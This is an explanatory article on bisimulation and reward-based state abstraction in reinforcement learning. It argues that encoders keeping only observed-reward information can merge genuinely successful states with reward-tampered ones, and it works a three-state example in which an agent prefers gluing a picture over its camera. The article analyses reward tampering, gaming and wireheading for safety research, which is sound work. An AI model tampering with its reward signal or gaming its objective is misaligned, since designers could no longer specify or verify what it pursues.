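# Bisimulation and reward-based state abstraction: when tampered and genuine states become one

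## Background: reward, tampering and compressed states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of a number called reward. An agent that works from camera images receives far more detail than it needs, so engineers often train an encoder, a component that compresses each situation into a short internal description. Some encoders keep only the details that bear on present or future reward. Bisimulation is a strict version of this approach that treats two situations as one when they bring the same reward now and each action leads, with the same probabilities, to situations that also match in this way.

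A problem arises if the agent can also get reward without doing the task. Tampering with the reward signal may produce the same rewards as success, and an encoder that keeps only information relevant to those rewards may then represent success and tampering identically. A goal that depends only on this representation could not favor real success over tampering. Whether this happens depends on how the encoder works, how tampering affects later rewards, and where the agent's goal gets its information.

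### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) define this with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

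*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for placing the mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A state records where the robot and the mug are and whether the mug is whole. The actions are movements of the wheels and gripper, and the transition function includes the chance that the mug slips.

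A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ once for every step of delay, or r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and learning means finding a policy with the highest value. Suppose the robot is two steps from the sink and γ is 0.9. Delivering a mug to the sink gives a reward of 1, breaking it gives −1, and either outcome ends the episode. If the policy always delivers the mug, the value is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it breaks the mug at the last step one time in ten, the value falls to 0.81 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.648.

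### Observed and intended reward

In a real machine some sensor or program has to produce the reward number, and it can go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built this possibility into the decision process. Their version has a true reward function, written Ṙ, which gives the reward that the designers meant to give in each state: the intended reward. It also has a corruption function C, which takes the state and the intended reward and returns the number that the agent actually receives. That number is the observed reward:

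R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C(shower, x) = 1 whatever x is. In a room where the sensor works, C(room, x) = x. If the intended reward is 1 when the house is clean and 0 when the robot stands in the shower of a dirty house, the observed reward is 1 in both cases. The clean house is a genuine state, in which high observed reward comes from success at the task, and the shower is a tampered state, in which it comes from interference with the signal.

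Because C depends on the state, corruption does not average out over many visits as random noise does. The shower shifts the reward in the same direction every time. Everitt and colleagues considered the milder assumption that observed and intended reward never differ by more than a small amount, but set it aside because all their examples violate it.

The agent observes R̂ but never Ṙ. Removing Ṙ and C from the model leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and transitions and with R̂ as its reward, and an algorithm that learns from reward alone learns about that process. Many different pairs of Ṙ and C produce the same R̂, which is why Everitt and colleagues could prove that, without some limit on C, no agent is safe from doing badly. The corruption does not change the states, however. A robot with access to the full state could tell the shower from a clean kitchen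 at once, because its inputs include the tiles and the running water, and only compression can remove that difference.

### Tampering and gaming

Interference with the signal belongs to a wider class of failures called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) say reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. They show that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, a proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward can be safe from hacking only if the proxy or the true reward is constant.

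*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. Gaming exploits a mistake in how someone wrote the reward, while tampering changes the machinery that produces it. The standard example of gaming is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points and losing every race. The agent didn't change the scoring program, which rewarded hitting targets even when the boat lost. Everitt and Hutter explain that an agent normally changes the world to meet its objective, whereas a tampering agent changes the objective to fit the world as it is.

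They sort tampering by the part that the agent interferes with. The agent may change the reward function itself. For example, a cleaning robot could rewrite the program that computes its reward so that every room counts as clean. Where people's ratings train the reward function, the agent may interfere with that feedback, for instance by manipulating the user into giving good ratings or by preventing the user from giving any. The agent may also give the reward function false inputs, for instance by gluing a picture of a tidy room over the camera. A self-driving car tampers with its inputs if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear at the destination, and then stops driving. Input tampering is not sharply distinct from gaming, since a reward function that accepts a glued picture has a weakness that the agent exploits. The shower robot's short circuit also counts as tampering, and the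 definition doesn't require the robot to have planned it.

In a small grid world from the same work, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two other tiles hold the weights that the reward function gives to rocks and to diamonds, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The designers want only diamonds, but the agent gets the most reward by setting both weights to +1 and delivering everything. This is tampering because the designers regard those two tiles as part of the reward function. The decision process itself does not mark them as special, and Everitt and Hutter note that one cannot tell from a standard Markov decision process whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. An abstraction computed from S, A, P and R̂ therefore has no "tampered" label to preserve. It preserves the distinction only if tampered and genuine states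 also differ in something else that it keeps.

The corruption function covers both gaming and tampering, and for much of what follows we could treat them alike. But a designer who notices gaming, as with the boat in the lagoon, can rewrite the scoring rule, whereas with tampering a better rule does not help once the agent has replaced it. It is therefore natural to look for a remedy outside the reward signal, and the agent's internal description of the world is an obvious place to start.

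### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a map φ from the full states to a smaller set of latent states. In deep learning, φ is an encoder, a neural network that turns an input such as an image into a short list of numbers. The abstraction merges two states when φ maps both to the same latent state.

Driving is a simple example of why state abstraction is useful. Echchahed and Castro point out that the color of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road don't matter for navigation, but the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians do. A driving agent that ignores the trees needs less experience to learn, and what it learns in two cities carries over more easily to a third. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives an indoor example, an abstraction that keeps where the dishes are and how dirty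 they are but ignores the wallpaper.

The engineer still needs a rule for separating relevant details, such as the dishes, from irrelevant ones, such as the wallpaper. One common method trains the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the original image from the latent state. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), Zhang, McAllister and colleagues object that such an encoder has to store even the shapes of the clouds above a road, because the reconstruction needs them. They wanted a driving agent to encode two views of a road identically if only the clouds differed, so they defined relevance by reward. They count an element of the state as relevant if it influences the current reward, or if it influences something later that affects reward.

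That rule refers to itself, and bisimulation makes it exact. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward from both and leads from both into each class of equivalent states with the same probability. Which member of the class the agent lands in does not matter. The paper calls bisimulation a lossless abstraction because it preserves everything that matters for the reward function supplied, even though it discards other details, such as the clouds. If that function is R̂, the abstraction is lossless for observed reward but carries no guarantee for intended reward.

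Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that the purpose a latent state is trained for determines what it must retain and, by implication, what it should discard. Kim adds that preserving more information does not in itself make a latent state better. This is sound advice when the training signal matches the purpose, but if the signal is corrupted, the state may discard information the purpose requires along with irrelevant detail.

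However, the amount of reward an agent earns is not a reliable guide to what it represents. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines agents that steer a hidden automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, toward an accepting state. The experimenters know the automaton's state at every step, so they can check whether the agent's network encodes it. They find that this encoding must be measured separately from success at earning reward, and that a stronger optimizer only partly restores the match between the two.

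### The merging argument

An agent that maximizes observed reward has no reason to prefer a clean house to the shower, with or without an encoder, because R̂ is 1 in both. Merging the two states becomes a separate problem for "utility agents", a proposed solution that Everitt and Hutter (2016) discuss in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* and credit to Bill Hibbard. A utility agent scores its internal representation of the world instead of the signal it receives. For example, a chess agent assigns 1 to winning positions on the board, so it gains nothing by making its sensors report a win. This requires a representation in which a real win and a faked one look different, and the merging argument is a reason to doubt that a reward-based encoder provides one.

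1. The encoder merges any two states that do not differ in observed reward, now or after any course of action.
2. Some genuine state and some tampered state do not differ in observed reward, now or after any course of action.
3. The agent's goal is a function of the latent state alone.

Conclusion: the goal gives that genuine state and that tampered state the same score, and so cannot prefer the real success.

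Premises 1 and 2 give φ(g) = φ(t), where g is the genuine state and t is the tampered state. By premise 3, the goal scores a state s as u(φ(s)) for some function u, so u(φ(g)) = u(φ(t)), even though Ṙ(g) is 1 and Ṙ(t) is 0. This holds for every u, so choosing the goal more carefully does not distinguish the two states, and neither does training u on reliable human judgments while the encoder stays fixed.

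Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. The phrase "do not differ in observed reward" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the probabilities of whole reward sequences, only their averages, or only the value of the best policy, and abstractions differ in which of these they compare.

Premise 1 comes from the literature on abstraction. Zhang and colleagues describe bisimulation as grouping states only if every sequence of actions yields the same rewards from each of them. They note that the associated distance measure does not depend directly on the state space, so the pixels can change without affecting bisimilarity. A trained network may fall short of this mathematical ideal and keep distinctions that its training objective did not require, and an encoder trained on something other than reward need not satisfy the premise at all.

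Premise 2 takes its vocabulary from Everitt and colleagues, whose corruption function allows two very different states to have equal observed reward. Their model does not imply that the rewards stay equal after every course of action, which is a much stronger condition. For example, when the robot steps out of the shower, its sensor recovers and its observed reward drops, whereas a robot that walks from the kitchen to the hall of a clean house loses no reward. One such action is enough to keep the two states from being merged. Premise 2 seems the most open to objection of the three premises, and it holds most naturally when tampering is complete and permanent.

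Premise 3 describes the utility agent. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter warned that it may be very hard to write a utility function for an opaque representation such as a neural network's. In 2019, they added that a reward model reading the agent's beliefs would need to distinguish beliefs about actual diamonds from beliefs about fake observations of them. Both warnings concern the difficulty of finding the right concept in the representation, but once genuine and tampered states are merged, the representation no longer contains that concept. A designer can avoid this problem by basing the goal on something besides the latent state, such as the raw input, but must then handle the detail that the encoder was meant to remove.

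No published paper appears to make the full argument. The closest ones concern sensors in general. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system trained to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a human observer to confirm success. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the observer would pass all three checks. The training data do not distinguish making such an object from bringing real food, so they leave the system's goal undetermined, although the system may represent the difference perfectly well. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that in some sense does not "know" whether there are really smiling humans or only tampered sensors, and so would be unable to answer the question honestly. The merging argument describes one specific way this ignorance could arise, in which the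 training objective itself treats the difference as irrelevant.

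## A three-state example solved with exact bisimulation

The merging argument requires a genuine state and a tampered state that an encoder could justifiably merge. A three-state decision process can provide both and is small enough to solve by hand.

The agent begins in Start. If it chooses "work", it reaches Success with probability 0.5, and if it chooses "tamper", it reaches Tampered with probability 0.9. When an attempt fails, or when the agent chooses "wait", it stays in Start. No action leads out of Success or Tampered. The cleaning robot fits this description if half its attempts to clean the room succeed, nine in ten of its attempts to glue a picture over the camera succeed, and neither result is ever undone.

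| State | Observed reward | Intended reward | "work" | "tamper" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | Success 0.5, Start 0.5 | Tampered 0.9, Start 0.1 | Start |
| Success | 1 | 1 | Success | Success | Success |
| Tampered | 1 | 0 | Tampered | Tampered | Tampered |

The agent collects the reward of whichever state it occupies at each step.

### The definition of bisimulation

*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) traces bisimulation to work by Milner and Park on systems without probabilities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes in 2003 by adding rewards.

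Let B be an equivalence relation on the states, that is, a way of sorting them into non-overlapping classes. B is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a and every class C:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

P(C | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to a state in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

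This definition refers to the classes it defines, so we propose a grouping and then check it. We can use observed reward to check the grouping {Start}, {Success, Tampered}. Success and Tampered both bring reward 1, and from either of them every action leads into the class {Success, Tampered} with probability 1. Both conditions hold, so the grouping is a bisimulation. Success leads only to Success, and Tampered only to Tampered, but this difference doesn't affect the second condition because the two destinations share a class. Matching the states because their futures match is circular, but harmlessly so, because their observed rewards never differ.

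A grouping that leaves all three states separate passes the same check, so the definition permits the merger but doesn't require it. Choosing the largest bisimulation does require it, because that bisimulation groups every pair of states that any bisimulation groups. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) distinguishes the largest bisimulation from the many smaller ones. Premise 1 of the merging argument assumes an encoder that compresses as far as the largest one does.

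### Partition refinement

Checking every possible grouping is impractical in a large process. The standard method, partition refinement, starts with groups that are too big and splits them only when necessary. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, took the method from algorithms that shrink automata and adapted it to decision processes.

1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same reward for every action.
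2. For each state and action, add up the probability of moving into each current group.
3. Split any group whose members differ in one of these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits.

The comparison in step 3 is common in practice. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) describes its use in PRISM, a probabilistic verification program, for Markov chains, which are processes without actions. According to *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025), refinement finds the largest bisimulation of such a chain in polynomial time.

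Carr (2026), in *When Is Forgetting Provenance Lawful?*, proves that refinement stops at the right partition for systems without probabilities, and the proof carries over to systems with them. Every round that splits a group adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the number of such rounds is at most the number of states minus the number of initial groups. Refinement also never separates bisimilar states. Two bisimilar states have equal rewards, so they begin in the same group. If no bisimilar pair has been separated up to some round, each group consists of whole bisimulation classes. The two states have equal probabilities of entering each class, and adding these probabilities gives equal probabilities of entering each group, so the next round keeps the states together.

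With observed reward, step 1 gives {Start} and {Success, Tampered}. From either Success or Tampered, every action keeps the agent in the second group with probability 1, so that group does not split. The procedure ends with two latent states, which we call Low (Start) and High (Success and Tampered).

With the intended reward, step 1 gives {Success} and {Start, Tampered}, because Start and Tampered both bring 0. But "work" leads to Success with probability 0.5 from Start and 0 from Tampered, so the second group splits, leaving each state in its own group. Only the rewards differ between the two runs. An encoder built on the intended reward would therefore keep the distinction that matters to the designers, but the agent never observes that reward.

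### Why the agent tampers

The two latent states form a decision process of their own. From Low, "work" leads to High with probability 0.5, "tamper" with probability 0.9 and "wait" never. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* connects bisimulation to the older idea of lumpability, which concerns groupings of a Markov chain's states that leave the grouped process Markovian. Merging Success and Tampered into High keeps the process Markovian, because knowing which of the two the agent is in doesn't help predict what follows.

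With discount 0.9, the value of High satisfies V(High) = 1 + 0.9 × V(High), so V(High) = 10. Suppose the agent repeats an action that leads from Low to High with probability p. The value of Low is then

V(Low) = 0.9 × [p × 10 + (1 − p) × V(Low)], or V(Low) = 9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

For "work" this gives 4.5 / 0.55 ≈ 8.18, and for "tamper" 8.1 / 0.91 ≈ 8.90.

| Action repeated in Start | Value by observed reward | Value by intended reward |
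|---|---|---|
| "work" | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| "tamper" | 8.90 | 0 |
| "wait" | 0 | 0 |

The agent tampers because it reaches High sooner that way, in about 1.1 attempts on average compared with 2 by working. The earlier arrival accounts for the whole difference of 0.72 in value. In the compressed process, both actions lead to the same latent state, and tampering is the more reliable of the two.

As with the shower robot, compression does not cause this choice. If work succeeded 90% of the time and tampering only 50%, the agent would choose work, with or without an encoder. The reply that merging leaves an agent with no motive to tamper therefore holds only if tampering is no easier than the task.

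### Utility functions on merged states

Compression does change which goals a designer can give the agent. The reason is a lemma that the merging argument already used: if φ(s) = φ(t), then u(φ(s)) = u(φ(t)) for every utility function u on latent states, because a function assigns a single number to each input.

If φ comes from a bisimulation, scoring later latent states instead of the current one does not get around the lemma. For any fixed sequence of actions, two merged states give every sequence of future latent states the same probability. For one action, this is the second condition of the definition. For a longer sequence, the first action leads to each class with the same probability from both states, and by induction, the probabilities of later latent states do not depend on which member of the class the agent reaches. A utility function on whole sequences of latent states therefore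 has the same expected value from Tampered as from Success under the same actions.

The three-state example leaves very little choice of goal. Let u assign x to Low and y to High. Observed reward is 0 in Low and 1 in High, so

u = x + (y − x) × observed reward.

Every utility function on the latent states is a linear function of observed reward, possibly with a negative slope. Its value from Start is 10x plus (y − x) times the observed value in the table above. The agent does best by tampering if y is greater than x and by waiting if y is less than x. It is indifferent if they are equal, so no choice of x and y makes working the single best action.

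Training u on accurate human judgments runs into the same limit. Suppose people label visits to Success with 1 and visits to Start and Tampered with 0, and the designer fits u to these labels by least squares. The fit assigns High the average of its labels, which is 0.5 if half the visits to High were genuine, and the agent tampers because 0.5 exceeds Start's value of 0. Suppose instead that people label visits to Tampered with −1. If tampered visits outnumber genuine ones, High's average falls below 0, so the harsher label makes the agent wait forever but still can't make it work.

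The lemma does not apply to a goal that also depends on actions. If the designer subtracts 0.66 from the agent's score for each attempt to tamper, the value of tampering falls to (8.1 − 0.66) / 0.91 ≈ 8.176, just below the 8.182 for working, so the agent works. The penalty is easy to define in this example because one action is named "tamper". A real robot chooses movements of its wheels and gripper, and the movement that hangs a picture on the wall may be nearly the same as the one that hangs it over the camera. To penalize the right movements, the designer would need the state information that the encoder discarded.

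### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The lemma matters most for the utility agents that premise 3 describes. Hibbard (2011) proposed them in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to Ring and Orseau, who had argued that several kinds of agent would choose to feed themselves false observations through a "delusion box" placed between them and the world. The utility of Ring and Orseau's agents depends on their observations, whereas Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model. He compares this to how he judges his dogs' happiness when they are out of sight, based on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

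Formally, the agent takes its history h of actions and observations and selects the program q that best explains it, the one that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is a prior that favors short programs. The program has internal states that the agent does not observe directly. Writing z for a history of these internal states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all possible z.

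In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment consists of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed cycle, apart from a 1 percent chance of disruption at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets utility 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because doing so would make it lose track of the hidden variable and guess less accurately. In another example, the agent predicts a variable it can observe, and its expected utility is 0.875 per step with honest observations and 0.5 with false ones.

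These agents behave well because their models contain the variable that the utility function refers to. In the three-variable example, the two visible variables run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to record a position in that cycle, so a program that explains the observations must include at least one more variable. The model includes the hidden variable because it has to predict observations, which bisimulation on observed reward does not require. If Low and High replaced the internal states of Hibbard's program, the lemma would apply to a utility function defined on them, and the agent would have no reason to prefer Success. Whether a model trained on observations always keeps the needed difference is a separate question, since a delusion box changes the observations too.

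Hibbard acknowledges a related weakness. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts as a specification, such as a description of a person and of good health, which the agent must later match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Merging may cause a failure that is harder to notice. The robot is in High whenever it has cleaned the room, so a specification of a clean room could match High, and there would be no missing match to reveal the problem.

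*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later defense of model-based utility, acknowledges that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility function, and recommends updating both as the agent gains experience and computing power. This is reasonable advice for an inaccurate model, but the two-state model predicts observed reward perfectly, so more experience with that reward would never give the agent a reason to split High.

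In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter specify what a utility function needs to rule out wireheading, their word for an agent subverting its own reward or evidence. They split each state into an inner state, which covers the world apart from the subversion, and a delusion function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent receives. An agent gains nothing by deluding itself if its utility depends only on the inner state. This isn't guaranteed when utility may depend on the delusion, and their counterexample is a utility function equal to the deluded reward.

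In the three-state example, the inner state is "task not done" in both Start and Tampered, so a utility function that meets Everitt and Hutter's condition must give those two states equal utility. By the lemma, a utility function on Low and High must give Tampered and Success equal utility. Only a constant function meets both requirements. Everitt and Hutter also allow a relaxed condition, under which delusion may change utility by at most a small amount ε. The utility of Success can then exceed that of Start by at most ε, so in this representation an agent with almost no incentive to delude itself also has almost no incentive to do the task.

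### The exact condition for merging

Success and Tampered merge because the observed reward from either state is 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. If transitions are deterministic, two states are bisimilar exactly when every action sequence yields the same observed rewards from both. Suppose s and t meet this condition. Any first action then leads to two states that also meet it, so grouping states this way satisfies the definition of a bisimulation. Conversely, bisimilar states have equal rewards now and move to bisimilar states after each action, so their rewards are equal at every step.

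The condition must hold exactly for every action, including those the agent never takes. If "wait" restored the robot's camera once in a million attempts, Tampered would no longer be bisimilar to Success, though the two would still be close under the graded measures that apply to fragile tampering.

When transitions involve chance, comparing states on fixed action sequences is not enough to establish bisimulation. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) contrasts bisimulation with trace equivalence, under which two states match if every action sequence gives the same probabilities of observation sequences. Carr shows that trace equivalence is the weaker requirement, again for systems without probabilities.

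In a process with chance, the phrase "no later action sequence" has to include plans that respond to what happens along the way. For example, an agent may have two buttons. From state A, pressing either button leads to a room where a lamp shows which button will now bring permanent reward, and each is equally likely to be the right one. From state B, pressing either button leads to a room without a lamp, where each button has a one-half chance of bringing permanent reward. In both rooms, a wrong press means no reward ever again. Any sequence of presses fixed in advance has a one-half chance of reward from A and from B. But an agent that looks at the lamp before it presses always succeeds from A and succeeds only half the time from B, so A and B are not bisimilar.

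## Representations that keep only reward sequences or values

Some abstractions are less strict than bisimulation and keep less information. Engineers like them because learning is faster with fewer latent states. They also broaden the merging argument, because a coarser rule may merge the states that bisimulation merges as well as further pairs of genuine and tampered states.

### Reward-predictive representations

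Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, call a map φ from states to latent states reward-predictive if some function f satisfies

f(φ(s), a₁, …, aₙ) = E[(r₁, …, rₙ) | s, a₁, …, aₙ]

for every state s and every sequence of actions. The right-hand side lists the average reward at each step when the agent starts in s and takes these actions. The left-hand side must produce the same list from the latent state alone. No policy appears in the condition, so it also covers actions that no sensible agent would take.

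Their example, Column World, is a 4 by 4 grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right and gets reward 1 whenever it enters a cell in the rightmost column. The agent's row doesn't affect reward, so φ can reduce the 16 cells to 4 latent states, one for each column. Success and Tampered from the three-state example can likewise share a latent state, because the difference between them doesn't affect reward.

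The clustering algorithm finds such a map from recorded experience. It starts with all states in one cluster. A neural network learns to predict the immediate reward of each action, and the algorithm separates states whose predictions differ by more than a threshold. It then estimates each state's successor features, which are the discounted number of times the agent is expected to visit each current cluster after a given first action. It splits any cluster whose members differ too much in these features, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. In Column World, the two leftmost columns start in the same cluster because no single move from either earns a reward, and a later round separates them. The proof of convergence assumes small prediction errors and a discount factor below 1/2, although higher discount factors also worked in the simulations.

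A harder test used pictures of a combination lock with three dials, each showing a handwritten digit. The right-hand dial was broken and had no effect on reward, and the lock opened when the other two both showed 9. From 10,000 recorded trajectories, the algorithm recovered 100 latent states, one for each setting of the two working dials, after discarding less than 0.5% of the data as spurious clusters.

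Lehnert and colleagues then froze the encoder and reused it on three altered locks with new mechanics and combinations. Over 20 runs of 100 episodes on each lock, the agent with the frozen encoder outperformed an agent that started from random weights. An agent that started from a network already trained to open the first lock did worse than both.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, gave an agent sequences of 20 tasks, each with nine states and built on one of two hidden three-state abstractions. The agent could store abstractions and reuse them. It needed only two to earn the optimal reward when it chose them by how well they predicted reward sequences, but at least four or five when it chose them by how well the resulting policy performed.

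Reusing a frozen encoder also carries its omissions into the next task. In one of the altered locks, the left dial was broken instead of the right, so the encoder discarded the right digit even though it now mattered. The agent still did well, because it could set the center dial to 9 and then keep turning the right dial until the reward came. A workaround like this would not help with a goal defined on latent states. If an encoder trained on observed reward has merged Success and Tampered, freezing it keeps them merged, even in a later task where reliable human scores distinguish the two.

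### Equal averages without bisimilarity

The defining equation compares average reward sequences. In a deterministic environment, the average is the only possible sequence, so the equation allows exactly the mergers that bisimulation allows. When outcomes involve chance, it also allows mergers that bisimulation rules out.

Suppose two states, Single and Repeated, both bring reward 0 now, and the agent's actions have no effect from either one. From Single, one coin flip decides whether every later reward is 1 or every later reward is 0. From Repeated, a fresh coin flip decides the reward at each step. Both have the expected reward sequence 0, ½, ½, ½, …, so a reward-predictive map may merge them. They are not bisimilar, because Single leads with probability ½ to a state with reward 1 forever, and Repeated never leads to such a state. Single could describe a tampered state, where a picture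 is glued over the camera and the glue either holds for good or fails for good. Repeated could describe a genuine state, where the camera is uncovered and visitors leave the room clean half the time.

Lehnert and Littman (2020), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example, with a steady reward of ½ in place of the fresh flips. They show that the form of the latent states affects which states a model can merge. If each latent state is a label written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of the possible next labels is a list of their probabilities. A model that predicts this average and the immediate reward exactly can therefore merge only bisimilar states. If latent states can be any vectors, the vector for "½ forever" can lie midway between those for "1 forever" and "0 forever", so the averages match even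 though the probabilities differ.

The 2022 algorithm uses its clusters as labels, so two members of a cluster have equal successor features only if each action takes them into every current cluster with equal probability. With exact predictions, the algorithm therefore performs partition refinement and separates Single from Repeated. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* says that its algorithm never splits states with equal expected reward sequences, but this pair is an exception. The algorithm produces bisimulation, although the definition would permit further merging.

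The further merging can do harm by combining states with different values. In the two-button example, a lamp may show the agent which button brings permanent reward. The states before the lit room and before the unlit room have the same expected rewards for every fixed sequence of presses, so a reward-predictive map may merge them. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward before the correct press, an agent that follows the lamp has value 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 in the state before the lit room and 4.05 in the state before the unlit room.

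This is also a problem for Lehnert and Littman's theorem that a reward-predictive representation supports accurate value predictions for every policy defined on its latent states. The theorem holds if the latent states are labels. With arbitrary vectors, however, the unlit room's vector can lie midway between those of the two lit rooms, which makes every one-step prediction exact. A policy that follows the lamp then has two different values from the same latent state.

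### Trace equivalence

Zhang and colleagues, like many others, describe two states as bisimilar if every sequence of actions yields the same rewards from both. In a random process, this description fits trace equivalence better. Trace equivalence compares the probabilities of whole reward sequences, which is stricter than comparing average rewards. For instance, it separates Single from Repeated because the chance that the next three rewards are all 1 is ½ from Single and ⅛ from Repeated.

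Castro, Panangaden and Precup prove that the relation between trace equivalence and bisimulation depends on what a trace includes. If traces include the exact states visited as well as the rewards, trace-equivalent states are always bisimilar, but bisimilar states need not be trace-equivalent. For example, Success and Tampered are bisimilar, but their traces differ after one step because the states visited are different.

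Suppose instead that a trace records only the rewards and, for each state visited, the group of states that share its immediate rewards. Bisimilar states are then always trace-equivalent, but the converse need not hold.

Their counterexample has a single action and two starting states. From both, the rewards are 0, then 1, and then either 1 forever or 2 forever with equal probability. Which of the two it will be is determined at random on the first move from one starting state and on the second move from the other. Every reward sequence has the same probability from both starting states. But after one move, the future rewards are fixed in the first case and still random in the second, so the states the agent has reached are not bisimilar.

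Castro, Panangaden and Precup obtain bisimulation by comparing traces repeatedly. They first group states by immediate reward. They then compare traces that record these groups, split any group whose members differ, and repeat with the finer groups until the partition stops changing.

They also consider an agent that cannot see the state and instead holds a belief, a probability distribution over states. For beliefs, trace equivalence coincides with a strong form of bisimulation, in which the beliefs that follow each observation must match one by one, but not with a weaker form that compares only the probabilities of reaching each class of beliefs. So trace equivalence and bisimulation agree in deterministic processes and for this strong form, but the common gloss is wrong for Markov decision processes in general.

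### The ladder of abstractions

An agent that only has to act well can discard still more information. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges five kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest, with bisimulation at the fine end and an abstraction that preserves only a best action at the coarse end. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes what each one preserves.

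Adding three new kinds of tampering to the three-state example shows which states each coarser representation merges. All three give an observed reward of 1 at the current step.

- In Flickering, a damaged sensor returns 0 or 2 at random at every later step, whatever the agent does.
- In Loose, the picture stays over the camera unless the agent chooses "wait", which lets it fall and returns the agent to Start.
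- In Fresh, the glue holds for one step under any action, and the state then becomes Loose.

| What the abstraction preserves | Additional state it can merge with Success |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between classes (bisimulation) | Tampered |
| The value of each action under every policy | Flickering |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Fresh |
| A best action and its value | Loose |
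| A best action | Start |

"Every policy" here has to mean every policy that acts alike in merged states, since otherwise even bisimilar states could have different values.

With a discount of 0.9, every action in Success has value 10. Flickering also has value 10 under every policy, because its later rewards average 1, but it is not bisimilar to Success because the individual rewards are 0 and 2. Fresh has value 10 only if the agent avoids waiting once the picture is loose. A policy that always waits gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from Fresh and 10 from Success.

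In Loose, "wait" is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 8.90 ≈ 9.01, against 10 in Success, so an abstraction that preserves the value of every action must keep the two states separate. The next abstraction preserves only a best action and its value. It can merge the two states because "work" is a best action in both and is worth 10 in both. An abstraction that preserves only a best action can merge all these states, including Start, because "tamper" is a best action in each of them.

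Lehnert, Littman and Frank found the same collapse in a 3 by 3 Column World where only a move right into the last column earns reward. Moving right is always best, so a single latent state is enough to find the optimal policy. With only that state, moving right seems to earn reward a third of the time, and the agent can no longer predict when it will.

The loose abstraction, which preserves only a best action and its value, matters most for the merging argument. Under bisimulation, a single action that undoes the tampering is enough to separate a tampered state from a genuine one. Under the loose abstraction, that action makes no difference unless the best policy takes it, and an agent that maximizes observed reward has no reason to uncover its camera. Premise 2 of the merging argument then requires only that tampering last as long as the agent acts optimally by its observed reward, not that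 it be permanent under every action.

Walsh and colleagues describe a harmless case of the same effect. In their grid world, a color variable sets the penalty for an action that changes the color. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep the color. But the best policy never takes that action, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value keeps the agent's position and drops the color.

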